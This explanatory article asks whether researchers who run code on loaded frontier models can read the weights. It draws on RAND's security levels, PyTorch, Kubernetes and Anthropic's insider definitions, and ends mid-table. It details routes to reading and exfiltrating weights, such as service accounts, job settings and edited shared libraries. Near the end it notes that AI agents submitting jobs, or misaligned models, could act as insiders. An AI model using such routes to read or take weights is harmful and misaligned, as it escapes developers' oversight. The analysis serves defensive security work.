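# Does running code on a loaded AI model amount to having its weights?

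## What are model weights, and where are they when a model runs?

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fairly short program that sets out a series of calculations and an enormous list of weights used in them. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer. Partly for that reason, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable ("frontier") models secret. One common measure of how well they protect the weights is how many employees can access them.

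That number is hard to determine because a researcher may have no permission to open the file that stores the weights, yet run programs every working day on the machines that compute with them. Whether such a researcher "has access" depends partly on what the phrase means and partly on how the machines work.

### Weights and checkpoints

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected processing nodes, in which a weight is the strength of one connection. Training software sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network a vast number of examples and, when the output is wrong, adjusts the weights slightly so that later outputs improve. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages fit the model to particular uses,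 mostly by adjusting the same weights further.

Training software also saves the weights to disk at intervals, and engineers call each saved copy a checkpoint. Training uses so many chips that some will fail, and without a checkpoint the run would have to start again. Researchers can also load an early checkpoint and a late one to compare how the model behaves. A developer therefore has many copies to protect, and one from near the end of training may be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model.

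A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, each taking up 2 bytes, has weights totalling 1,000 billion bytes, or one terabyte (1 TB). This is a realistic size. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, though it relies on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Where the weights sit while the model runs

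A drive that holds 1 TB fits in a pocket, but running the model takes much more hardware. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the hardware has to go through the weights again for every token. An ordinary disk is far too slow to deliver them. Developers therefore use accelerators, which are specialised chips (GPUs or TPUs) with their own fast memory. Before the model can run, software has to load it, which means copying the weights from storage into that memory.

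An accelerator with 80 GB of memory holds less than a tenth of the 1 TB model. The weights alone would fill 12.5 accelerators, so the model needs at least 13, and in practice more, because the same memory has to hold intermediate results. Servers often carry eight accelerators each, so an engineer would probably split the weights across two servers, with 62.5 GB on each of the 16 accelerators. Newer accelerators have more memory, so fewer would be needed, but the model would still be split across several.

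Loading a model copies its weights, so while it runs there are at least two copies, one on disk and another spread over the accelerators. Developers can encrypt the copy on disk, but Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, explained in an interview that the vast majority of systems at the time had to decrypt their data before they could use it (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

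The numbers a model computes as it runs are separate from its weights. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer transforms that vector with its own weights and passes the result on. In the 1 TB model, each vector has 16,384 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, that is about 33 kilobytes, roughly one thirty-millionth of the size of the weights. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, spend much of their time on these vectors.

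Developers keep their accelerators in clusters, large groups of machines on a fast network, and many teams share them. To use some of the machines, a researcher submits a job, which consists of a program and a request for, say, 16 accelerators. The scheduler, software that tracks which machines are free, picks two servers and starts the program there. The program loads a checkpoint and does its work, which might be further training, a test for dangerous abilities, or a look at the internal vectors. It then writes its results to storage and stops, and the scheduler gives the servers to someone else.

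In a chat service, by contrast, the developer's own program keeps the weights loaded around the clock and answers requests, and users never run their own code on those machines. RAND considers five settings in which an organisation may have to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, public service through an API (an interface to which other software sends requests), and installation at another organisation that runs the model itself. All five require a full set of weights in accelerator memory somewhere.

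### Three kinds of access

"She has access to the model" may mean that she can open the stored file. If so, she can copy it like any other large file, and the developer's permission list will normally show that she can. Even RAND's lowest security level calls for a log of which account accessed the weights and when.

It can also mean that she can run code on machines where the weights are in memory. If she can run arbitrary code, rather than only select from approved operations, that code can usually read the weights too, because it has to reach them to compute with them. The permission list may not mention this, in which case her effective access, meaning her practical ability to read the weights, is wider than the access it lists.

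It can also mean only that she sends queries and receives answers. At least 700 million people a week use leading AI systems, according to Bengio and colleagues, nearly all of them in this way. Nevo says in the interview that everybody therefore has access to the weights in some sense, through a very limited interface. A rival can train a smaller model to imitate the answers, which is called distillation. RAND includes reconstructing a model from its answers in its list of attacks, though its experts were very unsure how feasible this is. Still, a count of people with access would be useless for security if it included every chatbot user, and it is harder to decide whether to count a researcher who runs code.

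### Reading the weights and taking them away

Every job that uses a model has to read its weights. Exfiltration is the further step of moving the weights out of the systems where they belong to a place where somebody else can use them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists employees and contractors with privileged access among the people who might do this.

For most secrets, reading them and taking them away are hardly separate steps, since anyone who reads a password can walk out of the building with it. A model's architecture is nearly as portable, and RAND observes that an engineer can take it away in their head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which adapts RAND's framework to the methods developers use to improve their models, notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can convey some of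 these methods. Weights are too large to take away like this, since no one can memorise 500 billion numbers. Somebody who has read all of them inside a cluster still has to get them out over a network or on a physical device, and sending the 1 TB model over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours. RAND considers this size an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent.

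A person may be able to read the weights but unable to steal them. This distinction matters to developers that want to protect their weights without locking out their researchers. A developer that publishes an access count should say whether it is counting the people who can read the weights or the people who could steal them.

### Why theft matters, and why developers count people

A stolen copy of a model runs without the safeguards that sit outside it, such as the developer's ability to watch what people ask and close the accounts of those who misuse the service. Other safeguards are part of the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many limits on content and use often reside in the weights. A thief takes those limits too but can then train them away, and Nevo thinks that almost nothing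 is then left to stop the misuse of the model.

Stealing the weights also spares a thief the cost of training the model. RAND cited 2024 figures of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while answering queries cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Bengio and colleagues now put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief would still need hardware to run the model, which for the 1 TB example is a couple of servers, and knowledge of the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

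Luisa Rodriguez raised the fair objection that a stolen model soon goes out of date. Nevo accepted that this matters for competition between countries, though even there a theft might give years of advantage. He thought it mattered much less for misuse, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after the developer has released a better one.

RAND knew of only one, arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. These were Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral. Nevo gives little weight to the Llama case because Meta was giving that model to almost anyone who asked and meant to release it anyway. The argument for guarding weights therefore rests mainly on what a thief could do with a copy, and much less on past thefts.

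The number of people who can take the weights matters because each one adds to the chance of a leak. If *n* people can take them, and each independently refrains with probability *p*, the chance that nobody takes them is *p* to the power *n*. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagines a chief executive who has 50 such employees and is 98 percent sure of each, which Nevo thinks is more trust than any chief executive could justify. The chance that all 50 refrain is 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36 percent, so a leak is more likely than not. The chance that nobody leaks is 67 percent with 20 people and about 0.2 percent with 300.

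These results are not reliable forecasts, because they depend heavily on the 98 percent figure, which is a guess. At 99.9 percent, the chance that all 50 people prove trustworthy is 95 percent. The calculation also assumes that colleagues decide independently, but a grievance can spread through a team, and a suspicious colleague can stop a theft. Nevo said in the same interview that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. If 98 percent were right for them, theft would be close to certain, yet RAND could identify only a leak or two of leading models anywhere. Either insiders are more reliable than that or some thefts have gone unnoticed. Nevo called his estimate somewhat simplistic, and it is most useful for showing that each additional person adds risk and that small doubts about individuals add up quickly over a large group.

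An outsider who takes over an employee's laptop or login can do whatever that employee could do, so even an honest employee with access is a possible way in. RAND makes this point when it recommends reducing the number of people with authorised access, though its experts disagreed about that recommendation.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Its team interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion): 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, 12 information security specialists from government and industry, 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and 2 specialists in insider threats. It also reviewed academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage. From this material the team sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, listed 38 methods of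 attack, and scored how feasible each method was for each class. Each security level is the protection needed to hold off one class, and it includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 is meant to hold off amateurs, SL2 most professionals who attack opportunistically, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought nobody could meet SL5 in 2024. The levels reflect expert judgement, and RAND does not offer them as a compliance standard. The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose.

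The relevant boundary for a researcher who runs jobs on a loaded model is between SL2 and SL3. RAND does not include insiders among the threats that SL2 must withstand, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level at which RAND asks a developer to plan for threats from its own staff and to limit how many of them can access the weights.

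## Why can someone who runs a job on a model usually read its weights?

A researcher's code and the model's weights end up inside the same running program, and an ordinary program has no internal barrier that keeps one part from reading another part's data. Earlier barriers, such as logins, file permissions and encryption, keep some people out, but not the person who launched the job.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well the 1 TB model from the earlier example answers 10,000 chemistry questions. She doesn't have permission to open the checkpoint file. She writes a program that loads the model, asks it the questions and saves the answers, and she submits the program to the cluster with a request for 16 accelerators.

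### From submission to result

The job first needs an identity to run under on the cluster. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters that use Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and manages programs on a group of machines. Under Kubernetes, a job can act through a service account, an identity for software instead of a person. When the job tries to read the checkpoint, the storage system can check that account's permissions. The account must have permission to read the file for the job to load the model, but the researcher doesn't need to be on the file's permission list.

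The job receives the decrypted checkpoint, and the loading software spreads it over the 16 accelerators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of what RAND's highest security level would require, describes accelerator memory as a place where data is unencrypted during computation.

The loading software is a set of functions that the researcher's own program calls, so it doesn't keep her code from reading the weights. An operating system gives each running program, or process, its own area of memory and stops other ordinary processes from reading it, but it doesn't stop one piece of code from reading another's memory within the same process. A job on 16 accelerators commonly runs as 16 processes that work in step, and each contains a copy of the researcher's code along with the code that defines the model.

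The software framework then makes the weights easy to find. In PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for building and training neural networks, any code in the program can get a model's weights with the expression `model.parameters()`. PyTorch also offers a `state_dict`, an ordinary Python dictionary that pairs the name of each layer's parameters with the array of numbers, so a program can easily save, alter and restore it. According to the PyTorch reference documentation, the function `get_parameter` returns a single array when given its name.

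PyTorch's tutorial demonstrates the `state_dict` on a small network for images, which has five layers with weights and 62,006 parameters in total. A two-line loop prints the name and dimensions of every array. The same loop works on a language model, except that each process in a split model may list only its own share. None of these functions requires a password, and engineers use them for routine tasks such as checking that a checkpoint loaded correctly or finding the layer whose numbers have grown too large.

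At the end, the job writes its results to storage. The researcher meant to save 10,000 answers, but her program could also have saved the average weight in each layer, or the weights themselves if the storage had room and the developer's other controls allowed it. A thief would still have to get that file out of the cluster, but the researcher could read the weights for as long as her job was running.

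### Why encryption does not change the outcome

Encryption protects data from people who lack the key. At SL2, RAND asks for 256-bit encryption of stored weights, a dedicated system to manage the keys, and no unencrypted weights on public channels. These measures protect against someone who steals a disk or taps the line between two data centres. Stronger encryption wouldn't stop the researcher's program from reading the weights, because the program is the intended recipient and gets them in decrypted form.

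People can use some other secrets without being able to read them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) compares weights with the private keys that vouch for websites and with the keys to cryptocurrency. Owners can keep many such keys offline and put those that must stay online in hardware that uses a key without releasing it. That hardware works because a key has few uses, mainly signing and decrypting, which a designer can build into a chip. Weights take part in every calculation the model makes, and researchers keep inventing new calculations to try on them. Existing methods for computing on numbers that stay encrypted are far too slow for a large language model.

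The same post proposes accelerators that would keep the weights encrypted until they reach the chip. This would help against an attacker who had broken into the storage system or the server around the accelerator. It would not by itself stop the researcher, because the accelerator runs her code. To stop her, the developer would also have to restrict the hardware to approved code, so she could no longer run whatever code she wrote.

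### Why removing the right to open the file does not either

Removing researchers from a checkpoint's permission list may not stop them from reading it, because the right to launch a job can carry other rights with it. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who may create jobs in a namespace (a named section of a cluster, often one team's) implicitly gains access to many of the other resources there, including stored passwords, keys, and storage volumes that a job can attach. A job can also run as any service account in the namespace, so whoever creates it gains that account's permissions. The document concludes that "boundaries within a namespace should be considered weak".

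It advises putting resources that need different levels of trust in different namespaces. This works well for a colleague who does not need the model, because none of her jobs can then load it. But the researcher with the chemistry questions does need to load it. If the developer lets her jobs into the namespace with the weights, she can read them there, and if it does not, she cannot do her work. The developer faces the same choice over whether to let the service account read the file. The only way to avoid that choice is to have another program hold the weights and answer her requests, which means replacing the direct job with a service.

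In a 2024 description of its clusters, OpenAI wrote that several people had to approve a request for access to the storage that held weights, and that the access expired after a set time. It also wrote that researchers must have sufficient access to the computing infrastructure to be productive, but it did not say whether a researcher needed the storage approval before launching a job that loaded the weights. If a service account's standing permission was enough, the list of approvals would leave out people who could read the weights through their jobs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that it has reduced standing privileges, which are rights that an account holds all the time. This shortens the period in which somebody could misuse them, but a job still needs those rights while it runs.

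Removing the file permission is still worthwhile because it prevents a casual copy to a laptop and forces any reading to go through a job, which the scheduler can record. At SL2, RAND calls for a record of both direct access to the weights and every use of code that can access them. But an honest job and a dishonest one both begin by loading the whole checkpoint, and a security team can't tell from a record of that loading what the code did afterwards.

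A cluster's settings can also let someone outside the project reach a model that her own job never loaded. Kubernetes warns that a job with special privileges can gain control of the machine it runs on, and that a job with free access to the machine's file system can read data from other jobs there. Most clusters can block this, and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it controlled the privileges of research jobs. Blocking it protects a model from other jobs on the same machine, but doesn't change what someone running a job on that model can read.

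### What training, interpretability and evaluation need

Training has the strongest claim on the weights because its purpose is to change them. For each batch of examples, the program works out how much a small change in each weight would affect the error. This quantity is the gradient. In its simplest form the update is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

The PyTorch tutorial sets the learning rate to 0.001, so a weight of 0.520 with a gradient of 2 would become 0.518. (The tutorial also carries over part of the previous change, which this sum leaves out.) The program passes all the model's parameters to the optimiser, the part of the framework that performs the update. A full training run reads and rewrites all 500 billion weights at each step and saves them at intervals, so its code needs read and write access to the whole model. Not everyone who starts a training run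 needs to be able to alter that code, and somebody who only supplies new examples may not need to.

Interpretability researchers mostly leave the weights unchanged, but they want to read and change the model's intermediate values, at points nobody can list in advance. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool Anthropic built for this. A researcher tells the tool where a model is stored, and the tool loads it onto as many accelerators as needed. She then connects to it and attaches her own functions to named points inside the model. A function might record the values that pass through, or set one neuron to zero to see how the answer changes.

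Garcon sends these functions, which can contain any Python code, to the machines that hold the model and runs them there because this is faster. For example, the team regularly searched possibly millions of pieces of text for the ten that most excite a given neuron. A function running next to the model can keep a running top ten and discard everything else. Sending all the values back to the researcher would have made the task orders of magnitude slower, according to Elhage and colleagues. So the feature that lets researchers read the weights was there for a good scientific reason, and a developer who switched it off would lose that speed.

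The tool also had a command that returned any array of weights by name. This was a convenience, since researchers could already download the weights from storage. Anthropic used Garcon for essentially all its interpretability work at the time, and other teams used it to explore models informally. This was one company in 2021, when its models were much less capable, and its arrangements may be quite different now. The research has since moved to commercial models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was offering to customers.

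RAND's 2024 report recommends that at SL3 even authorised users lose direct read access to the weights, and it proposes several ways for them to work under that restriction. It adds that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, satisfy none of these proposals because they provide full weight access. The report names no products and includes no survey, so this is weak evidence about how many teams work this way. Its description of the software is credible, though, because it fits both PyTorch's public documentation and Garcon.

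Evaluation differs from the other jobs because many evaluations could run through the same kind of service that customers use. To score the chemistry answers, the researcher needs only the text the model produced. Some evaluations also use the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token, and a few look for signs of deception in its internal values. Even evaluations that could use a customer service may run as jobs, because a model still in training has no public service, and a team that already has a job system will find it convenient for putting a large set of questions to a new checkpoint.

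OpenAI's 2026 post groups together the environments where the company trains and evaluates its models, which suggests how close the two activities can be. It also mentions running frontier models in research clusters, but it does not say how much freedom evaluators have to write code there. If they can submit arbitrary code to those clusters, they can read weights that their work does not require them to see. Sending the same questions through a query service would remove that access, because it comes from where the evaluation runs.

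RAND holds that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. The draft SL5 standard is consistent with this view. Thiergart and colleagues list systems for training, inference (running the model to get answers), fine-tuning and interpretability as needing direct weight access. A person can still ask a question without having access to the weights that the server uses to answer it.

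### Cases that test the word "usually"

Large models run on several machines, so a job might see only one machine's share. In the example, each of the two servers holds 500 GB, or half the model. This split seldom protects much, because a researcher's code normally runs on every machine assigned to her job. In Garcon, one process for each accelerator carried out every request, and the tool gathered the pieces for the user, so a researcher with that arrangement can read all the weights. If the developer confines her code to one server and she cannot choose which, she can read half. If later jobs may land on the other server, the restriction only delays her, because she can read the other half then. Access to half the weights should still be counted as partial access, since RAND warns that for some model designs even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

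A researcher whose job trains a small add-on to a frozen model can read all of the model's weights. In this common form of fine-tuning, which takes relatively little compute, the original weights stay fixed and only the add-on's weights change. A square array in the example model might have 16,384 rows and columns, or about 268 million weights. An add-on made of two thin arrays, each 16,384 by 16, has about 524,000, or 0.2 percent as many. Freezing only stops the optimiser from changing the original weights. The model still needs them to produce an answer, so they are in memory as usual and the researcher's code can read them. A legitimate job of this type saves a small file, so a very large one is easier to notice.

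A user who can change a job's settings but not its code can sometimes read the weights, depending on what the settings control. She cannot if they are a short list of values, such as the number of steps or the choice of an approved dataset, and the program checks them. Many settings allow more than this. Some name a file of code for the program to load, which lets her read the weights just as if she had written the program. Others choose where the program saves a checkpoint, which is enough if she can open that location. In Kubernetes, the description of a job is itself a settings file that specifies which software to run, under which service account and with which storage attached, so someone who can edit all of that can run arbitrary code. At SL2, RAND puts configuration files that affect security in the same sensitive category as code that can access the weights.

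Whether the user of a hosted endpoint, a network address that accepts requests for a model, can read the weights depends on which requests the endpoint accepts. If it takes only text and returns only the model's output, she cannot read them. Her program and the model are separate processes, normally on machines belonging to different people, so she gets only what the endpoint returns. Garcon was also a server that people connected to over a network, but it accepted their code and returned weights on request. Several people could connect at once, and a colleague who connected to a model that somebody else had loaded had the same access as the person who loaded it.

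Finally, someone may be able to edit a library (a package of shared code) that other people's jobs import. When a job starts, the library runs under that job's identity and can read whatever the job can read. The editor therefore has effective access to more models than a typical researcher, because her code runs in every job that uses the library. Outside attackers have tried this route too. RAND's list of attacks cites a case from December 2022 in which somebody compromised a package that PyTorch depended on. At SL3, RAND asks that code with access to the weights use as little external software as possible, and that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the rule. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it required approval from several people before changes entered its deployed infrastructure code. Unless such a rule is in force, the editor can act alone to read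 the weights of models she has never run a job on, and a list of the people who launch jobs will not include her. Under the rule, she needs a reviewer who agrees to the change or misses what it does.

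## Do developers and security standards count these researchers as having access?

RAND counts these researchers as having access, and so does Anthropic, on the most natural reading of a definition it adopted in 2025. Much of the other wording used by developers and security standards leaves the question open. Counting people as having access also doesn't necessarily mean guarding against them, since Anthropic used its definition to identify people its security standard did not aim to stop.

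The definitions are easier to compare when each is applied to the same person, an interpretability researcher at a frontier developer. She writes her own code and launches her own jobs on the company's best model. She cannot open the stored checkpoint, but her code can read the weights while a job runs.

The wording of some definitions covers researchers who run code on a loaded model. Others use a phrase such as "access to model weights" without explaining it. A developer could defend applying that phrase only to people on the weight file's permission list, or to everyone whose code runs alongside the weights. A company that leaves the phrase undefined can therefore omit these researchers from its access count without publishing anything false.

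### RAND counts code as well as files

At SL2, RAND restricts what it calls sensitive interactions, which include "direct access to the weights, code that can access the weights", and any code or configuration files that affect the system's security. Because the list includes code separately, it covers more than opening the weight file. The job the researcher runs is code that can access the weights, whatever the permission list shows. It counts even if it never prints or saves a weight, because RAND's wording requires only that the code "can" access them.

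SL2 therefore places fairly few requirements on her. She has to work from the company's internal network, or reach it through an encrypted connection, and prove her identity with a hardware security key. The system records what she does in a log that nobody can edit. Only relevant employees may have this kind of access, but RAND says these include "the full relevant development team", so a developer can meet SL2 and still let all its interpretability researchers run whatever code they like.

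The SL2 wording is broader than effective access in one respect. It covers a colleague who starts a fixed evaluation program that she cannot alter and that returns only a score. She is using code that can access the weights, but she cannot make it show them to her. A developer that took its access count from an SL2 log might therefore report too many people. For security, overcounting is better than undercounting, but it would make the number hard to compare with one based on file permissions.

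At SL3, RAND divides people more finely by access. One group may run arbitrary code on the weights in an environment that limits how much data can leave, another may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and a third may make copies. Each group has its own size limit, and everyone's permissions must be renewed periodically.

If the researcher's cluster is neither isolated nor subject to an output limit, her present arrangement fits none of these groups. RAND would count her as having access and require the developer to change how she works. A developer that claims to meet SL3 and publishes a single access count leaves out the important distinction between people who can run code under an output limit and people who can copy the whole model.

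### The SL5 draft counts systems, then grades people

Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard lists interpretability among the "systems requiring direct weight access". That doesn't necessarily mean it counts an interpretability researcher as having access, because the list is of systems and includes even those that answer chatbot users.

Under Thiergart and colleagues' scale, an organisation gives every position a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, "based on access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure". Covered models are those the organisation has decided need SL5 protection. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights.

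A person's level affects her life outside work as well as her permissions. At SenL-3 she must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 the organisation also interviews people who know her, and she must give notice of travel and acknowledge that some operations need two people's approval. SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after she leaves the organisation.

A researcher who works on a covered model without being its custodian seems to belong in the upper middle of the scale, perhaps at SenL-4, but the draft leaves the exact boundaries to a separate framework document.

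It would also change her job, because the draft allows only tested and signed code to run in the enclave that holds the weights and forbids interactive coding there. If she could no longer launch code of her choice, she might lose her effective access, depending on what the approved code let her do. The system she used would still have direct access.

### Anthropic's "sophisticated" insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that ties the safeguards the company applies to a model's abilities. Until 2026, the policy grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The version that took effect in October 2024 included internal employees among those attackers, along with criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate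 espionage teams (Anthropic, 2024).

A footnote narrowed the promise about employees. According to Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the footnote at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service would be an example. On 14 May 2025 the company amended the footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders as two separate groups, which it described as a minor revision.

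How minor it was depends on the meaning of "sophisticated". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the definitions. A basic insider does not have "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access to the machines that run the model or recruitment by a state. A researcher whose work gives her access to those machines therefore counts as one, even if she knows nothing about espionage. The definition doesn't mention skill, so an expert hacker in the accounts department is only a basic insider if she has no such access and no state has recruited her.

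The interpretability researcher launches jobs on accelerators that hold the weights and compute with them. It is hard to read "systems that process model weights" as excluding those machines, so on the ordinary reading she is a sophisticated insider, whether or not she can open the checkpoint. The definition describes her technical position better than a permission list would. It also puts her outside the group that Anthropic promised ASL-3 security would withstand.

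"Access" in this phrase has to mean more than sending queries, though. Every employee who asks Claude a question uses a system that processes model weights, so a literal reading would leave hardly any basic insiders. The natural reading covers only people who can log in to the machines or run their own code on them, which still includes the researcher.

The two definitions also overlap. An employee who has no access today but could ask for it is a basic insider because she does not "have" access, and a sophisticated one because she "can request" it. Presumably Anthropic meant the exclusion to take precedence, since otherwise the words about requesting access would have no effect.

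Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic uses a different phrase when it describes two-party control for "any employee needing access to model weights". The employee has to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The description doesn't make clear whether launching a job that loads the weights counts as needing access to them. If the check applies only to people who want the file itself, the researcher could count as a sophisticated insider under the report's other phrase and still not need a second person's approval. Anthropic may have closed that gap in practice, but its published wording allows for it.

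Anthropic had already linked research tools to weight access in October 2024, when it published non-binding plans to give researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights" and to replace permanent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary grants. A researcher who moved entirely to the new tools might no longer count as a sophisticated insider, depending on whether she could still run code on the underlying machines. Temporary grants would not change her category, because the 2025 definition includes anyone who can request one. The 2025 report's account of the main controls does not mention the tools, but it covers only some of the more than 100 controls that the company had added.

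### Why Anthropic excluded them, and what critics objected to

The footnote gives no reason for the exclusion. In it, Anthropic promises only to strengthen these protections as it prepares for higher security levels. The rest of the policy suggests a reason. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 mainly out of concern that a model might help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security half of the standard was meant to protect the weights from thieves without state backing. Anthropic argues that further testing should confirm that the model would not add much to the ability of the excluded state programmes to do harm.

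This works for a state that already has its own weapons scientists, but it does not apply well to an employee. If a researcher steals the weights, what she could do with them is less of a danger than who might get them from her. She could sell them to a criminal group or post them online, making them available to the people ASL-3 was designed to keep them from.

A better argument for the exclusion is that people who need the model for their work are harder to stop than outsiders, and few companies would claim they can stop them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that even leading developers admit their current defences can't stop sophisticated insiders. But its example of a sophisticated insider is someone who works with a state intelligence service. Anthropic's definition also includes researchers with no such connection, so a reader who applied the paper's example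 to Anthropic's footnote would wrongly think the company had excluded only a handful of spies.

Defenders of the change added that a company already has commercial reasons to keep this group small and vet its members, so a public commitment about them would bring little extra safety. They also thought that at the model's level of ability, the main worry was individuals and small terrorist groups, and that a standard which stopped most opportunistic theft was enough. This is a reasonable position on how much security a model needs, but it doesn't help outsiders find out how many people the exclusion covers. Anthropic did not give that number in its 2025 report.

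The critics' main complaint was about the wording. Anthropic's models also run on partner companies' machines, which some of those companies' staff can reach. If "insider" includes those staff, the footnote excludes people at large technology firms that compete with Anthropic, even though the policy lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers it is supposed to withstand. The critics had good textual grounds for thinking that insiders meant Anthropic's own people, because the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" and the policy covers partners' environments under a separate heading. But security specialists often use "insider" for anyone with authorised access, including contractors and partners.

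Some defenders read the definition more narrowly, as covering only people with authorised access to the weights themselves. On this reading the researcher is a basic insider, because nobody has authorised her to open the weights, and ASL-3 therefore included a commitment to robust controls against her. If the definition is read broadly, she is a sophisticated insider and that commitment did not apply.

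The broad reading fits the text better. Anthropic wrote "access to systems that process model weights" here, but used "access to model weights" when it described two-party control. The broad reading also fits how the systems work, since running code on them is usually enough to read the weights. But even the company's own supporters could read the definition narrowly, which makes it a poor basis for counting who has access. Anyone using it would first have to ask Anthropic which reading the company follows.

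### What Anthropic's policy says in 2026

Anthropic later restructured the policy in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that the company cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

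In its own plan, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The commitment does not repeat the list of attackers or the definitions of insiders. Anthropic probably still does not claim to withstand sophisticated insiders at this level, because it designed the existing controls with that exclusion, but the commitment does not confirm this. A reader who has only the table of thresholds and safeguards would not learn of the distinction.

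Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the industry. It thinks developers would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons. That would include SL3's ban on direct read access, so the researcher would count as having access under RAND's definition, although Anthropic's text does not mention her.

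For models that could automate the work of whole research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain no significant help towards causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to bind everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. This includes the researcher, since a standard that covers people with the most access also covers people with less.

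The recommendation is stronger than the 2025 standard, but it applies only once models reach that threshold. Models would reach it if, for example, they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The company's unilateral plan for that stage is less demanding than the recommendation. Anthropic would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. That might catch the researcher if she tried to steal the weights, but under this plan Anthropic does not promise to make the theft impossible.

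The plan describes these insiders as "humans as well as AI systems themselves". An AI agent that can write code and submit jobs is in the same technical position as the researcher, because its jobs can also read the weights, but any count of people leaves it out. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specific to it.

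### Wording that leaves the question open

OpenAI's 2024 approval rule for weight storage concerns the file and does not address jobs that load the weights, so it does not settle whether the researcher counts as having access.

Another developer's framework comes closer to including her. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its commitment to "limit unauthorized access to LLM training environments, code, and parameters". The developer lists training environments separately, recognising that the place where jobs run needs protection as well as the file. But the researcher is authorised to use that environment, and the commitment leaves unclear whether she is also permitted to read the parameters inside it. The review similarly calls for more detail on what counts as unauthorised access.

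*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* has the same difficulty with "privileged access", its phrase for employees and contractors who might steal or misuse a model. In computing, a privileged account often means an administrator's account, which the researcher may not have. A developer that read the phrase this way could report on its administrators and leave out most of its researchers, while one that took it to mean any access denied to ordinary staff would include them.

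These definitions differ so much that one organisation's can't be inferred from another's. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI therefore each need to be read separately. In any such document, whether the researcher counts as having access depends on what follows the words "access to". She counts if the document refers to systems that process the weights or code that can read them, but not if it refers to a stored file. An unexplained reference to "the weights" or "the model" could mean either.

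| Source | Wording | Does the researcher count? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL2 | Sensitive interactions include "code that can access the weights" | Yes |
| RAND, SL3 | Separate groups for running arbitrary code under an output limit, working on an isolated network, and making copies | Yes, but the developer must change how she works |
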